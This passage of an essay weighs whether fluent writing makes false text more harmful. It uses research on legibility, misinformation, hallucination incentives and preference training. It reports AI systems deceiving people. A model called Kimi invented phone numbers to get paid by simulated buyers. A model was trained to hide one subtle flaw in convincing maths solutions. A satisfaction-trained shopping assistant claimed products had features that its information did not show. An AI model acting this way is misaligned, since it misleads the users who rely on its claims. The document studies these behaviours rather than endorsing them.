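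The software in the Bronx study is also old. *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* cites a recent comparison in which neural translations of hospital discharge summaries were as good as professional ones in Spanish but worse in Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. In the paper's own test, Bengali machine translations of cancer booklets contained more critical errors than professional ones. But only 16 percent of readers understood the purpose of the treatment after reading either kind, so most of the confusion must have had some other cause.

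### Claims that are clear enough to check

Clear writing can make a falsehood less harmful by letting the reader see what is wrong with it. A reader can check "Three boxes of 12 eggs make 38 eggs" by multiplying, but may miss the same mistake in a rambling paragraph.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems. They call a solution *legible* if people can understand it well enough to spot any errors. They gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. The decline was largest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where wrong solutions are most likely. When the researchers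 trained a model to write solutions that a smaller model could check, people's judgments became faster and more accurate as training went on.

This fits the idea that clarity exposes errors, but accuracy may have been lower because people accepted more wrong solutions, which is the harm in question, or because they rejected more correct ones that they couldn't follow. The solutions also differed in their steps, not just their wording. Difficulty sometimes helps readers catch errors, since more people noticed that Moses was the wrong man when the print was hard to read.

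The outcome also depends on whether the writer is trying to deceive. Kirchner and colleagues trained the same model to write wrong solutions that would convince the smaller one. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones were mostly sound, with a single subtle flaw, such as an equation that misstated the problem. People caught fewer of the later ones in a pilot study, though the researchers say the study has design flaws. Still, it makes sense that a deceptive writer could be clear about everything except the mistake.

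A precise claim is also no safer if the reader has no way to check it. One of the simulated buyers in Squire's experiment refused to pay strangers without some sign that they could be found, such as a phone number. A model called Kimi invented a phone number in 16 conversations with this buyer and got paid in all 16. Every number the models made up was in the 555 range that films use for fictional numbers, so a call would probably have exposed the lie, but the buyers' instructions limited them to the chat. A vague assurance would probably have been less convincing.

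Clarity helps people who can check a false claim to reject it, but it helps everyone else to understand and act on it. A bookkeeper is safer with a clear but wrong calculation than with a muddled one that has the same wrong total. This is a second exception to the strong reading, and a more ordinary one than the pill label.

Clear writing makes errors easier to find, but correct grammar hardly helps. "Three boxs of 12 eggs makes 38 eggs" is just as easy to check as the correctly written sentence. Correcting its grammar therefore removes any suspicion the mistakes caused without making the arithmetic error easier to find.

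### Whether quality is what limits misinformation

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) accept in *Misinformation reloaded?* that features such as a professional tone can make a source more credible, but they don't expect better-made falsehoods to mislead many more people.

Their main reason is that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. False stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user consumes very few of them, and a small, very active group consumes most. Low trust in institutions or strong partisanship sets this group apart, and its members could already find as many false stories as they wanted. Most other people get their news from a handful of popular outlets, so they would never see the improved falsehoods.

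Simon and colleagues add that AI can improve reliable news too. People see far more reliable news than misinformation, so the researchers estimate that the gain in appeal for misinformation would have to be 20 to 100 times larger than the gain for reliable news to outweigh it. If better writing made reliable news 1 percent more appealing, it would have to make misinformation at least 20 percent more appealing. None of the experiments comparing human and AI-written news found a difference close to that large.

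This argument is about the size of the harm. Correcting the grammar of a false article that nobody reads neither adds to the harm nor reduces it. So most of what Simon and colleagues say is compatible with both readings of van Deemter's claim. The exception is their suggestion that polish may conflict with other aims, such as seeming authentic. A rumour that passes as a neighbour's eyewitness account might be less convincing if it read like a press release. That would be another case of good writing making a falsehood less harmful, but they offer it only as a possibility.

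The argument also leaves out the texts van Deemter mostly wrote about. Simon and colleagues set aside false information that AI produces by accident, because they saw no clear way for such mistakes to spread and become a serious risk to society. But someone who asks a chatbot about a dose wants a true answer, so a lack of demand for misinformation doesn't protect them. A wrong answer can also harm them without spreading. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies, and that the effects could be worse elsewhere.

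Simon and Altay later reached the same conclusion about elections in *Generative AI and elections*, calling concerns "overblown in light of the available evidence". But *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people in which a misleading AI-written article influenced people's reasoning whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. Warning them in advance lowered their trust in AI-generated information generally, but did not reliably reduce the article's influence.

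These results don't contradict Simon and colleagues, because the experimenters showed everyone the article. But the results suggest that people avoid being misled mainly by not coming across misinformation, and are less good at resisting it when they do. People who get a wrong answer from a chatbot have already come across the misinformation, so they don't have that protection.

### False reports that nobody ends up believing

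A false text can also do harm without anyone believing it, because someone has to spend time rejecting it. Herley points out that spam harms everyone who receives it, and that the total harm to people who never fall for it may be many times what senders gain from those who do.

The harm is greater for people who can't safely ignore what they receive. Maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, have to look into reports of security flaws because a real flaw could expose everyone who uses the program. A language model can produce a detailed report of a flaw that doesn't exist. Even if the maintainer rejects it, checking it has taken time and delayed work on any genuine reports.

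Fluency probably increases the time maintainers spend on false reports. A maintainer might dismiss a garbled report at a glance, but would have to read the code to reject one that looks professional. Suppose a project gets 20 false reports a month. If better writing raises the time spent on each from five minutes to an hour, the monthly total goes from less than two hours to 20. Maintainers could keep dismissing clumsy reports quickly, but they would then miss real flaws found by people who write poor English.

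Clarity could instead reduce the time a false bug report wastes, because a report that names the line of code and the input that supposedly causes the failure is easy to test. A vague report may lead to days of questions before the maintainer can be sure the bug doesn't exist. The false reports that waste the most time are therefore likely to be well written but too vague to test easily.

Herley proposes putting the same kind of burden on scammers, by sending them plausible replies from people who will never pay. In one of the paper's examples, when real victims become ten times rarer, the share of the population that the scammer successfully attacks falls by a factor of about 1,000. The false replies have to look genuine, or the scammer will ignore them, but they don't have to fool the scammer for long.

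This kind of harm supports van Deemter's conclusion, though it doesn't require anyone to believe the falsehood. It also fits the original wording, because a maintainer who spends an afternoon checking a false report has taken it seriously.

### Exceptions and averages

The weak reading is harder to refute, because exceptions must be common or harmful enough to change the average. Misread labels could change it only if garbling often turned a small error into a much larger one. Scam emails could change it only if scammers still depended on expensive labour and used bad prose as their filter, and Herley's evidence doesn't show that they use it that way.

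Clarity is a more serious challenge to the weak reading. Among people who routinely check what they read, such as accountants, programmers reviewing code or teachers marking maths, clear falsehoods may well do less harm on average than muddled ones. If so, the weak reading is wrong about clarity for those readers, though it could still be right about fluency. But most people who ask a chatbot about a medicine do so because they don't know the answer. Clear wording does little to help them spot a wrong dose, and it makes the instructions easier to follow.

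## How much priority veracity should have

Van Deemter's premise is about texts that are already false, but a developer who improves a chatbot's writing improves it in right and wrong answers alike. Whether that does good overall depends on how often the chatbot is right and how much harm its mistakes do.

### When better writing does more good than harm

Let p be the chance that a text is true, B the benefit when a reader believes a true text, and H the harm when a reader believes a false one. Suppose better writing raises the chance that a reader believes a true text by ΔT, and a false one by ΔF. It does more good than harm if

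p × ΔT × B > (1 − p) × ΔF × H

If better writing raises belief in true and false texts equally, ΔT and ΔF cancel, and the condition becomes

p > H / (B + H)

For example, suppose believing a wrong answer does five times as much harm as believing a right one does good, so B is 1 and H is 5. The threshold is then 5/6, or about 0.83. Suppose also that better writing raises belief from 50 to 70 percent, whether the answer is right or wrong. The expected value of an answer is the chance that the reader believes it, multiplied by p × B − (1 − p) × H:

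| Chance that the answer is right | Value at 50% belief | Value at 70% belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | −0.10 | −0.14 |

Better writing makes the first chatbot 40 percent more useful and the second 40 percent more harmful.

Van Deemter's argument in effect sets p to zero. The left side of the condition is then zero too, so if better writing raises belief at all, it can only do harm. That is correct for a text known to be false, but a developer who knew which texts were false would delete them.

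The threshold changes if better writing doesn't help true and false texts equally. In the Twitter study, GPT-3's advantage over human writers was 12 percentage points for true tweets and 3 for false ones. If better writing alone produced gains of that size, the threshold would fall from 0.83 to 0.56. If it helped false texts twice as much as true ones, the threshold would rise to 0.91.

The same calculation can determine whether a chatbot should answer at all. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a marking scheme in which a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then scores better on average than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above t. A penalty of 5 points gives a t of 0.83, as in the example above, and a t of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3 (the paper misprints it as 2). Models don't necessarily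 follow such a rule when told it. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), four leading models scored worse at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 than they would have by never answering.

So if readers believe right and wrong answers equally often, better writing does harm only in answers the chatbot shouldn't give. When an answer has a 0.8 chance of being right and the threshold is 0.83, the chatbot should look it up or admit it doesn't know. Giving the same answer with worse grammar would reduce the harm but not remove it.

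There is an exception when readers can partly tell right answers from wrong ones. If readers believe 70 percent of the right answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones, and the chatbot is right 80 percent of the time, an answer is worth 0.16 on average. If better writing raises both rates of belief by 10 points, the value falls to 0.14. The answers are still worth giving, but they do slightly more good when written plainly. Even then, an honest hedge is probably better than clumsy prose, since hedges made people check the answers in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues.

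#### Choosing a value for harm

The result depends heavily on H, which is hard to estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* says the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but calls this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. It suggests stating a threshold in the instructions, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary.

In *NLG Evaluation*, Reiter (2026) judges that a medical system would be unacceptable if it gave good output in 99.9 percent of cases and harmful output in the other 0.1 percent. If the reason is that the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit, the average harm of a bad output must be more than 999 times the average benefit of a good one. That is plausible if the mistakes could kill someone and the good answers only save a phone call to a pharmacist, but much less plausible for advice about hay fever.

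Reiter may not be thinking in averages, though. In the earlier blog post on readability and accuracy, Reiter argued that some uses need a minimum level of accuracy in every text, so researchers should look at a system's worst output as well as its average. Averages can mislead. A chatbot that is right 99 percent of the time about history and 75 percent of the time about drug doses could have an average above 0.83, even though better writing made its answers about doses more harmful.

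### Whether to work on accuracy or on writing

The formula also allows a rough comparison of the effects of accuracy and fluency, which van Deemter's argument doesn't provide. When a reader believes an answer, changing it from wrong to right gains B + H, or 6 in the example, because it removes a harm and adds a benefit. Persuading one more reader to believe a right answer gains only B, or 1, and the fluency that does this also makes wrong answers more persuasive.

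Suppose readers start out believing half of a chatbot's answers. The table shows how much more accurate the chatbot would have to become to do as much good as a rise in belief:

| Accuracy now | Gain that matches a 20-point rise in belief | Gain that matches a 3-point rise in belief |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.7 points | 0.1 points |
| 90% | 2.7 points | 0.4 points |
| 95% | 4.7 points | 0.7 points |
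| 99% | 6.3 points (impossible) | 0.9 points |

For a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time, correcting fewer than three wrong answers in every hundred does as much good as making it far more convincing. At 99 percent, only one answer in a hundred is left to correct, so making the chatbot much more convincing would do more good than making it perfectly accurate. Accuracy should therefore have less priority as a system becomes more reliable, unless H is so large that even rare mistakes outweigh everything else.

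These figures don't account for how much work each improvement takes. Making a chatbot more accurate about medicine may take months, while correcting its spelling takes almost no work. But current chatbots make hardly any spelling mistakes. Reiter (2026) observes that text from language models is almost always fluent and readable, so evaluating its readability has become less useful, and researchers now put more emphasis on accuracy and omissions. If the writing can't get much better, most of the remaining room for improvement is in accuracy. This is a stronger reason to work on accuracy than van Deemter's, and it holds even if readers don't believe fluent falsehoods any more than clumsy ones.

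### Combining accuracy and fluency into one score

Developers rarely know p, B or H. They more often have scores for each text and need a rule for combining them. Suppose text A scores 3 out of 10 for accuracy and 10 for fluency, while text B scores 7 for accuracy and 5 for fluency.

| Rule | Text A | Text B | Preferred text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 6.5 | 6 | A |
| Minimum accuracy of 6 | Rejected | Accepted | B |
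| Accuracy multiplied by fluency | 30 | 35 | B |

The average looks bad here, but it would also rank B higher if accuracy counted for slightly more of the score, 60 percent instead of 50.

A better test compares two equally inaccurate texts. Suppose both score 2 for accuracy, but one scores 4 for fluency and the other 9. By van Deemter's argument, the more fluent text is worse because more readers will believe it. Averaging ranks it higher, by 5.5 to 3, and so does any weighted average that gives fluency a positive weight. Multiplying also ranks it higher, by 18 to 8. Only taking the minimum avoids this mistake, by rejecting both texts.

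Another weakness of multiplying is that it treats accuracy and fluency alike. A text with 3 for accuracy and 10 for fluency gets the same score as one with the numbers reversed. A fluent text with no accuracy at all scores zero, the same as a blank page. That matches the view of Reiter (2024), who calls a model useless in the lecture slides *Requirements* if it writes fluent but wrong medical reports. On Van Deemter's stronger claim, such a report is worse than useless because, unlike a blank page, it can mislead readers.

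The formula suggests a rule that does capture this. When readers believe true and false texts equally often, a text's value is proportional to belief multiplied by p minus the threshold. Scores can work the same way if we subtract the minimum from accuracy before multiplying by fluency. With a minimum of 6, text A gets 10 × (3 − 6), or −30, and text B gets 5 × (7 − 6), or 5. The two equally inaccurate texts get −16 and −36, so the more fluent one now ranks last. A simple minimum works nearly as well, because nobody should publish a text with a negative score. Above the minimum, fluency can count as usual.

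So van Deemter's argument supports a minimum level of veracity, but it doesn't show that veracity outweighs everything else. Once a text is accurate enough, the reason for distrusting good writing no longer applies. If veracity always came first, a barely readable text scoring 9.1 for accuracy would beat a beautifully written one scoring 9.0. With fluency scores of 1 and 10, the adjusted rule gives the first text 3.1 points and the second 30.

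A minimum accuracy score works only if the score reflects danger. If the score is the share of statements that are correct, a drug leaflet with 19 correct statements and one that gives a dose ten times too high gets 9.5 out of 10 and passes easily. A sensible rule would set a separate minimum for the dose.

Some accurate texts also do harm. If a chatbot tells an employer about a worker's illness, what it says may be true, and saying it clearly increases the harm. In the formula, B would be negative, and no level of accuracy would justify publishing the text.

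### What readers prefer

A developer who can't estimate B and H could instead ask readers which quality matters more to them. In *Generated Texts Must Be Accurate!*, Reiter says thirty years of research on language generation have shown that readers prefer accurate but poorly written texts to fluent but inaccurate ones. Reiter explains that someone making a decision can usually extract what they need from an accurate text, even if it is a hassle, whereas an inaccurate one may lead them to decide badly. In the post on readability, Reiter goes further and says many users would choose clunky texts that are always accurate over very readable ones that mislead in a few cases.

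The data Reiter cites come from the weather-forecast evaluation mentioned earlier, in which accuracy beat readability by 55 percent to 18. In the remaining 27 percent of cases, readers called neither forecast more appropriate. The evaluation was part of *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts*, in which Reiter, Sripada and colleagues studied how a program should turn wind data into words.

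Undated lecture slides by Reiter, also titled *NLG Evaluation*, describe how the evaluation worked. The researchers recruited just over 70 regular readers of marine forecasts and used five sets of weather data. Each set had three forecasts: one by a human forecaster, one by the program SumTime, and a hybrid that put the human's content into SumTime's wording. Each reader saw two of the three and said which was easier to read, which was more accurate and which was more appropriate.

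This is weaker support for Reiter's claim than it first appears. Readers judged accuracy themselves, and someone who liked a forecast overall may have rated it more accurate for that reason. The forecasts came from professionals and from a program designed for the job, so probably none was badly written or badly wrong. A preference for the slightly more accurate of two decent forecasts doesn't show that readers would accept a clumsy one. The study also didn't randomise the order of the forecasts.

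The hybrid offers a cleaner comparison, because it had the same content as the human forecast and differed only in wording:

| | SumTime forecast preferred to human one | Hybrid forecast preferred to human one |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to read | 41% to 36% | 51% to 17% |
| More accurate | 51% to 33% | 45% to 36% |
| More appropriate | 43% to 27% | 38% to 28% |

Readers found the hybrid much easier to read than the human forecast, but not reliably more appropriate. They did reliably find SumTime's own forecast more appropriate than the human one, and they found it more accurate and about as easy to read. This fits Reiter's view that content matters more than wording. But SumTime's lead in appropriateness was 16 points and the hybrid's was 10, and the difference between those leads could be due to chance.

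Sailors and oil-rig crews have good reason to care whether a forecast is right. Ordinary chatbot users care about accuracy too, but mostly about avoiding bad errors. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed 115,396 votes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and pick the better response. An AI judge scored each response for accuracy from 0 to 10. The researchers then estimated how an average user would choose between two responses that differed in only one respect:

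| Difference between the responses | How often the first one wins |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 against 3 | 73% |
| Accuracy of 10 against 7 | 57% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% |
| One standard deviation easier to read, by a readability formula | About 53% |

By these estimates, a long response that scored 7 would narrowly beat a perfect one of average length. Fradkin and colleagues also estimate that 16 percent of users give accuracy no weight. Accuracy mattered less for the kinds of question where people favoured long answers with lists and tables.

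These users behave a little as if they had a minimum standard for accuracy, since they penalize serious errors but care much less about further improvement. But they can penalize only the errors they notice. A response that scores 7 may contain one unsupported claim, and someone who had to ask the question is unlikely to spot it. The AI judge's scores are also imprecise. A second AI judge rescored a sample and agreed with the first on whether accuracy was low, middling or high for 81 percent of responses.

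A deeper problem with using preferences to set priorities is that people don't always prefer what helps them. Reiter's slides describe a test of BabyTalk, a program that summarises data about premature babies in intensive care. Thirty-five medical staff looked at past cases and chose a treatment. They chose correctly 39 percent of the time with summaries written by people, 34 percent with BabyTalk's summaries and 33 percent with graphs, yet they said they preferred the graphs. A preference for accuracy or polish is likewise only indirect evidence of which helps readers more.

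### Where veracity matters less or means something else

Van Deemter limits the claim about veracity to "most text genres at least". Fiction is the obvious exception, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also exempts it. Readers of a novel don't believe its events happened, so H is close to zero, the threshold falls to about zero, and better writing is nearly always an improvement. The exemption applies less to a story's background facts, because a reader could still get a wrong idea of how to treat a snakebite from a thriller.

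Brainstorming has a low threshold for a different reason. Suppose a programmer asks for 20 possible causes of a fault, and only one is right. Finding the right one saves two hours, and checking a wrong one wastes five minutes. With B at 120 minutes and H at 5, the threshold is 0.04, so the list is worth having even though each idea has only a 0.05 chance of being right. H is low because the programmer tests the ideas before relying on them. If someone took the first idea as established fact, H would be much higher.

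In other genres, it is unclear what counts as a falsehood. Van Deemter describes a pilot study in which experts check computer-written advertisements for errors. The researchers encourage them to overlook phrases such as "This place has an amazing atmosphere", because a disappointed customer would struggle to prove them false in court. Political essays are even harder to judge, since people disagree about what is true and what an essay has to include.

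#### Trivial errors

Some errors in factual texts hardly matter. Van Deemter notes that an evaluation of treatment advice for doctors would have to separate medically significant errors from the rest. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes no such distinction, which it acknowledges as a limitation.

BT-Nurse, another version of BabyTalk, wrote shift summaries that nurses used on a real ward. The nurses agreed that 90 percent of the texts were understandable, 70 percent accurate and 60 percent helpful. If the other 30 percent had been false and H had been 5, the summaries would have done far more harm than good. But staff who vetted the texts for anything that could damage care found nothing to remove. The nurses could also give a neutral answer, so some of that 30 percent may have had no errors. If a typical error does only as much harm as a correct summary does good, the threshold is 0.5,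 and 70 percent accuracy is enough.

#### True sentences that mislead

Putting accuracy first can also give too little protection. Van Deemter borrows an example of a half-truth in which a man boasts of his permanent job without mentioning that his employer is nearly bankrupt. A checker who examines each of his statements will find nothing false, but a bank that lends him money because of them may still lose it. In the calculation, p should therefore be the chance that the reader's conclusion is true, which may be lower than the chance that each sentence is true.

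Some researchers define "accuracy" in a way that doesn't cover omissions. *Accuracy, Fluency, and Utility* (Reiter, 2019) defines it as whether everything in the text is true and supported by the data. Whether the text includes the most important points falls under *utility*, meaning how far it helps the reader do a task. In a 2020 post, Reiter widened the definition of an accuracy error to include misleading wording and wrong inferences from context, but a text could still omit something important and count as accurate. A developer who sets a minimum for accuracy in the narrow sense therefore hasn't set one for veracity.

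The parts of veracity can also conflict. One leaflet might list 20 side effects of a drug, including one that is wrong, while another lists only five, all correct. Under Van Deemter's definition, the first leaflet fails by adding something false and the second by leaving out something essential, but the definition doesn't rank these failures. Which leaflet is better depends on which side effects are missing and what a patient would do about the false one.

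#### Accurate text that nobody can use

Reiter claims that readers prefer accurate but poorly written text, though Reiter (2019) points out a limit to this. If the language is bad enough, the text isn't useful, and nobody can tell whether it is accurate because they can't understand it. This is compatible with the claim if "poorly written" means awkward but intelligible.

The calculation gives the same result. Suppose a text is entirely true but so garbled that only 5 percent of readers learn anything from it. With B at 1, it is worth 0.05. The chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time and believed 70 percent of the time is worth 0.28, even if each error does five times as much harm as a truth does good. Its accuracy would have to fall below about 85 percent before the garbled text did more good.

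Reiter (2019) also warns against evaluating accuracy alone, because a trivial program could get the top score by copying ten facts from the data into fixed sentences. If only fluency were evaluated, an equally trivial program could do so by finding a report of an old football match and changing the names and the score. Reiter prefers to test whether a text helps readers make better decisions or change what they do. Such a test would count fluency, clarity and veracity only as far as they affect that result, so nobody would have to decide in advance how much weight to give each. It is also slow and expensive, so most evaluations use human ratings instead.

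## How training and evaluation reward fluency over accuracy

Developers use human ratings both to train and to evaluate language models, so training may not remove errors that raters overlook. But models start producing fluent falsehoods before anyone has rated their answers.

### Why models learn grammar more easily than facts

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* why this works better for grammar than for some facts. Grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur throughout the text, so a model can learn them and apply them to new sentences. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the text never mentions someone's birthday, the model can't work it out from other people's. It has still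 learned, however, that a date comes after "was born on".

They prove this by comparing writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Suppose half the statements in a test are valid and half are random errors, and the model accepts a statement if it gives it more than a certain probability. Then, roughly,

share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it sorts wrongly

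The exact formula subtracts two corrections. The first is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, which is small for birthdays because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies, which pretraining also tends to keep small. For birthdays it has never seen, the model can tell true statements from false ones little better than a coin toss. It gets almost half of them wrong, so almost every such birthday it writes will be false. Correct spellings are easy to tell from misspellings, so the formula doesn't imply any spelling mistakes.

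A related result concerns facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

Grammar used to be hard for programs as well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which chose each word based only on the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of" and has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". Later models use the whole sentence, which solves that problem but doesn't help with a birthday that isn't in the text.

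Some factual errors disappear as models improve. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered either two or three when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. A model with a search engine can also look up a birthday.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a mathematical proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. But the proof counts any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, and a model can avoid stating falsehoods by answering "I don't know". The paper also cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of how likely they are to be right. So a model could often decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong.

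### Why models guess

Models may decline to answer too rarely because standard tests don't reward it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rank "I don't know" below an answer judged fair despite containing something invented.

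Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess can raise a model's score but can't lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer far more often and made many fewer errors, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, so they can end up training the next model to guess.

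These benchmarks mostly don't score style. They encourage a model to answer when it should decline, and pretraining ensures that the answer will be fluent. Style matters more directly when people judge the answers.

### What preference training adds

In preference training, developers adjust a model toward answers that people rate highly, or that another model predicts they would rate highly. A rater can see at a glance whether an answer is clear and helpful in tone, but may need several minutes to check a date. A rater who doesn't check can rate a confident but made-up answer as highly as a true one.

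In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a small model, Llama-3-8b, as a shopping assistant before and after training it for user satisfaction. The user wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the price. The researchers varied the assistant's product information so that it showed the cheapest product had the feature, showed it lacked the feature, or didn't settle the question.

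| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After the training, more than 80 percent of responses got the top satisfaction rating, a much higher share than before. The model's beliefs, estimated from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, had changed much less than its claims, so it hadn't simply become confused about the products.

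Liang and colleagues also measured which kinds of misleading text were associated with worse purchases. After training, true but misleading statements did the most damage, followed by claims without evidence. "Empty rhetoric", defined as fluent and superficially persuasive text with no substance, had no reliable effect before or after training. This result is useful for van Deemter's argument because it suggests that smooth wording did little harm unless it came with a misleading claim. But every answer was reasonably fluent, so the experiment can't show whether clumsily written lies would have sold fewer products.

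The experiment is also close to a worst case, because the training rewarded immediate satisfaction and the user could not check the feature before rating it. Preference training can also make models more truthful. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites several versions that reduced errors such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The effect on accuracy probably depends on whether raters can recognise the errors.

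### What raters notice

Studies from the early 2020s suggest that raters often pay more attention to form than to content. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked people whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a program. Untrained readers did no better than chance with GPT-3. In a sample of 150 of the readers' explanations, about 47 percent of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling or tone, and 25 percent concerned content. Some readers took spelling and grammar mistakes as evidence of a human writer, while others took them as evidence of a program.

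Those readers were judging who wrote a text, so they had less reason to check its facts. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied the kind of rating that developers use in training. One group gave 900 texts, mostly written by AI, an overall score from 1 to 5, and another marked which of ten types of error each text contained. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

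In a second experiment, the researchers told models to write either cautiously or assertively, and themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error. Ordinary raters found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and missed more of them in assertive text. Cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than normal ones, apparently because they were shorter, but raters thought they contained more. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their checks weren't fully independent.

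Raters also had trouble judging one quality at a time. When Hosking and colleagues showed them an answer to a different question, they correctly called it irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though an irrelevant answer can still be true. Presumably raters formed a poor impression of the whole answer and let it affect every score.

Grammar and spelling mistakes appeared in fewer than 1 percent of the texts in the first experiment, too few to show how much raters would penalize them. Their rarity limits how much preference training can now reward fluency. If both answers in a pair are fluent, raters have to choose for some other reason, and confidence may be one. In the second experiment, the correlation between assertiveness and overall quality scores was 0.68.

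Early AI search engines also wrote fluent answers that their citations often failed to support. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) reports human evaluations of four engines' answers to a varied set of questions. The answers averaged 4.48 out of 5 for fluency, but their citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of the sentences. About a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to.

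Answers that seemed more helpful also tended to have less accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96. That figure seems to be calculated from the averages of the four engines, so it rests on very few points. Liu and colleagues suggest a fairly innocent explanation, that some engines copied sentences from the pages they cited, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant. A sentence may also be true even if its citation doesn't support it.

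Later work has made simple ratings look even less useful. Reiter reports that rating scales seem to work less well for problems of meaning in high-quality text, and that paid raters may use a language model to do the rating. When Liang and colleagues asked people to spot empty rhetoric, misleading truths and similar faults, the raters' agreement scores were only between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

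### How often models are wrong

Error rates depend heavily on the questions. By the scores Kalai and colleagues report, four leading models from late 2025 got 28 to 47 percent of SimpleQA questions wrong. But SimpleQA is meant to be hard, with questions such as which years the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. The same models would make far fewer mistakes on questions about capital cities.

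Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested five models that anyone can download, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked each model 142 factual questions, both in a clear version and in one missing a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

The models got 39.1 percent of their answers to the clear questions wrong. When the detail was missing, they asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they answered, and 52.0 percent of those answers were wrong.

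Answers containing a hedge such as "I think" or "might" were wrong 64 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the others. But about three quarters of all the wrong answers contained no hedge, so a reader who distrusted only the hedged answers would have accepted most of the errors.

The 39.1 percent is probably higher than people would see in everyday use. The researchers set the models to do as little reasoning as possible, and 14 of the questions referred to answer options that the models were not given. These models are also weaker than the best commercial ones.

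#### Whether rarer errors are harder to notice

As models improve, the errors that remain may be harder for readers to catch. If Kalai and colleagues are right, models make most of their mistakes on facts that seldom appear in print, and few readers will know those facts either. Most readers who would notice a wrong capital of France would miss a wrong date for Santa Anna. Sadi and colleagues found a similar pattern, with models getting 57.4 percent of specialist questions wrong and 34.0 percent of general ones across both versions. Neither study tested whether readers notice the errors, so the claim that they are harder to catch is an inference.

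Readers may be better off with rarer errors even if those errors are harder to notice. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10 percent to 2 percent, while the share of errors that readers miss rises from 50 to 90 percent. Readers would then accept a false answer 1.8 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. When errors become five times rarer, readers could accept more of them than before only if they had previously missed fewer than one in five. The experiments on medical answers and translations give little reason to think that readers caught errors that reliably.

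### Scoring fluency and accuracy separately

The simplest remedy is to ask for separate scores for style and accuracy, so that good style can't make up for factual errors. But if one person gives both scores, a good impression of the style may still raise the score for accuracy. It is safer to have different people judge each quality, or to have the accuracy judge check a list of claims taken from the text.

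*OPENLGAUGE* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025) describes a system in which five language models evaluate a text for one quality at a time. Each model marks the exact words at fault, explains the problem and rates its severity. A sixth model merges their comments, and the final score is the average of the five models' scores. Language models confuse one quality with another, so the instructions tell each model to judge only the quality it has been given.

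The system's scores had an average correlation of 0.68 with human judgments on two collections of news summaries, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4 and 0.17 for an older method that counts shared words. But human judgments are a weak standard if people miss errors in fluent text, because a program could match those judgments very closely by missing the same errors.

### Classifying the errors

A score for accuracy also has to define what counts as an error. Van Deemter offers a classification based on whether a text follows logically from its source and whether the source follows from the text. Suppose a weather program receives the information that the temperature is above 22 degrees:

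| Output | Follows from the source? | Source follows from it? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The temperature is above 22 degrees" | Yes | Yes | Well matched |
| "The temperature is above 21 degrees" | Yes | No | Too weak |
| "The temperature is above 23 degrees" | No | Yes | Too strong |
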